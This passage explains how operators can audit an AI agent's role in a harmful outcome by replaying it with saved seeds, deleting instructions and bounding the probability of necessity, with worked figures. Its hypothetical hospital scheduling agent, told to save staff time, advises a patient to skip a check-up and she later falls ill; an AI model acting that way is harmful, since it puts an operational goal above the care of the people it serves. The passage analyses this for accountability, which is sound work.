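An operator can examine the agent's own part in an event more directly because, as Beckers notes, we may be able to list all the causes of a program's behavior. The operator saves the agent's version, its instructions, everything it read and the random seed, the number that determines its random choices. If rerunning the agent with the same seed reproduces its actions, the record is probably complete. Even with a complete record, small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can prevent an exact match.

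The operator can then change one thing, such as deleting an instruction, and run the agent again. If the agent no longer takes the harmful action, the action depended on the instruction, given these random numbers.

A different sampling procedure could give a different answer even if it produced each action at the same rate as the original, just as equal ranking and the Gumbel-max model gave different harm rates for the same trial.

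Running the agent many times with new seeds avoids this problem. Suppose it takes the action in 60% of runs with the instruction and 3% of runs without it. Whichever sampling procedure the program uses, the lower bound on PN is then (0.60 − 0.03) / 0.60 = 0.95, so the instruction was very probably necessary for the action.

Replay is less useful when other people respond to the agent. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's appointments has an instruction to save staff time. It tells a patient that she can skip a check-up, so she stays at home and later falls ill. Replay might show that the agent would not have sent the message without the instruction. But the records contain only her response to the message she received, so nobody knows how she would have responded if the agent had acted differently. An operator with the same records for another program could replay that program too,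 but the operator can only simulate a patient, using assumptions about her behaviour.

A trial can provide part of the answer. Suppose 90% of patients attend without such a message and 40% attend with it. For a patient who received the message and missed her check-up, the probability that the message caused her to miss it is between (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.83 and 1. The hospital must still find out whether the check-up would have prevented her illness, which neither replay nor attendance figures can show.
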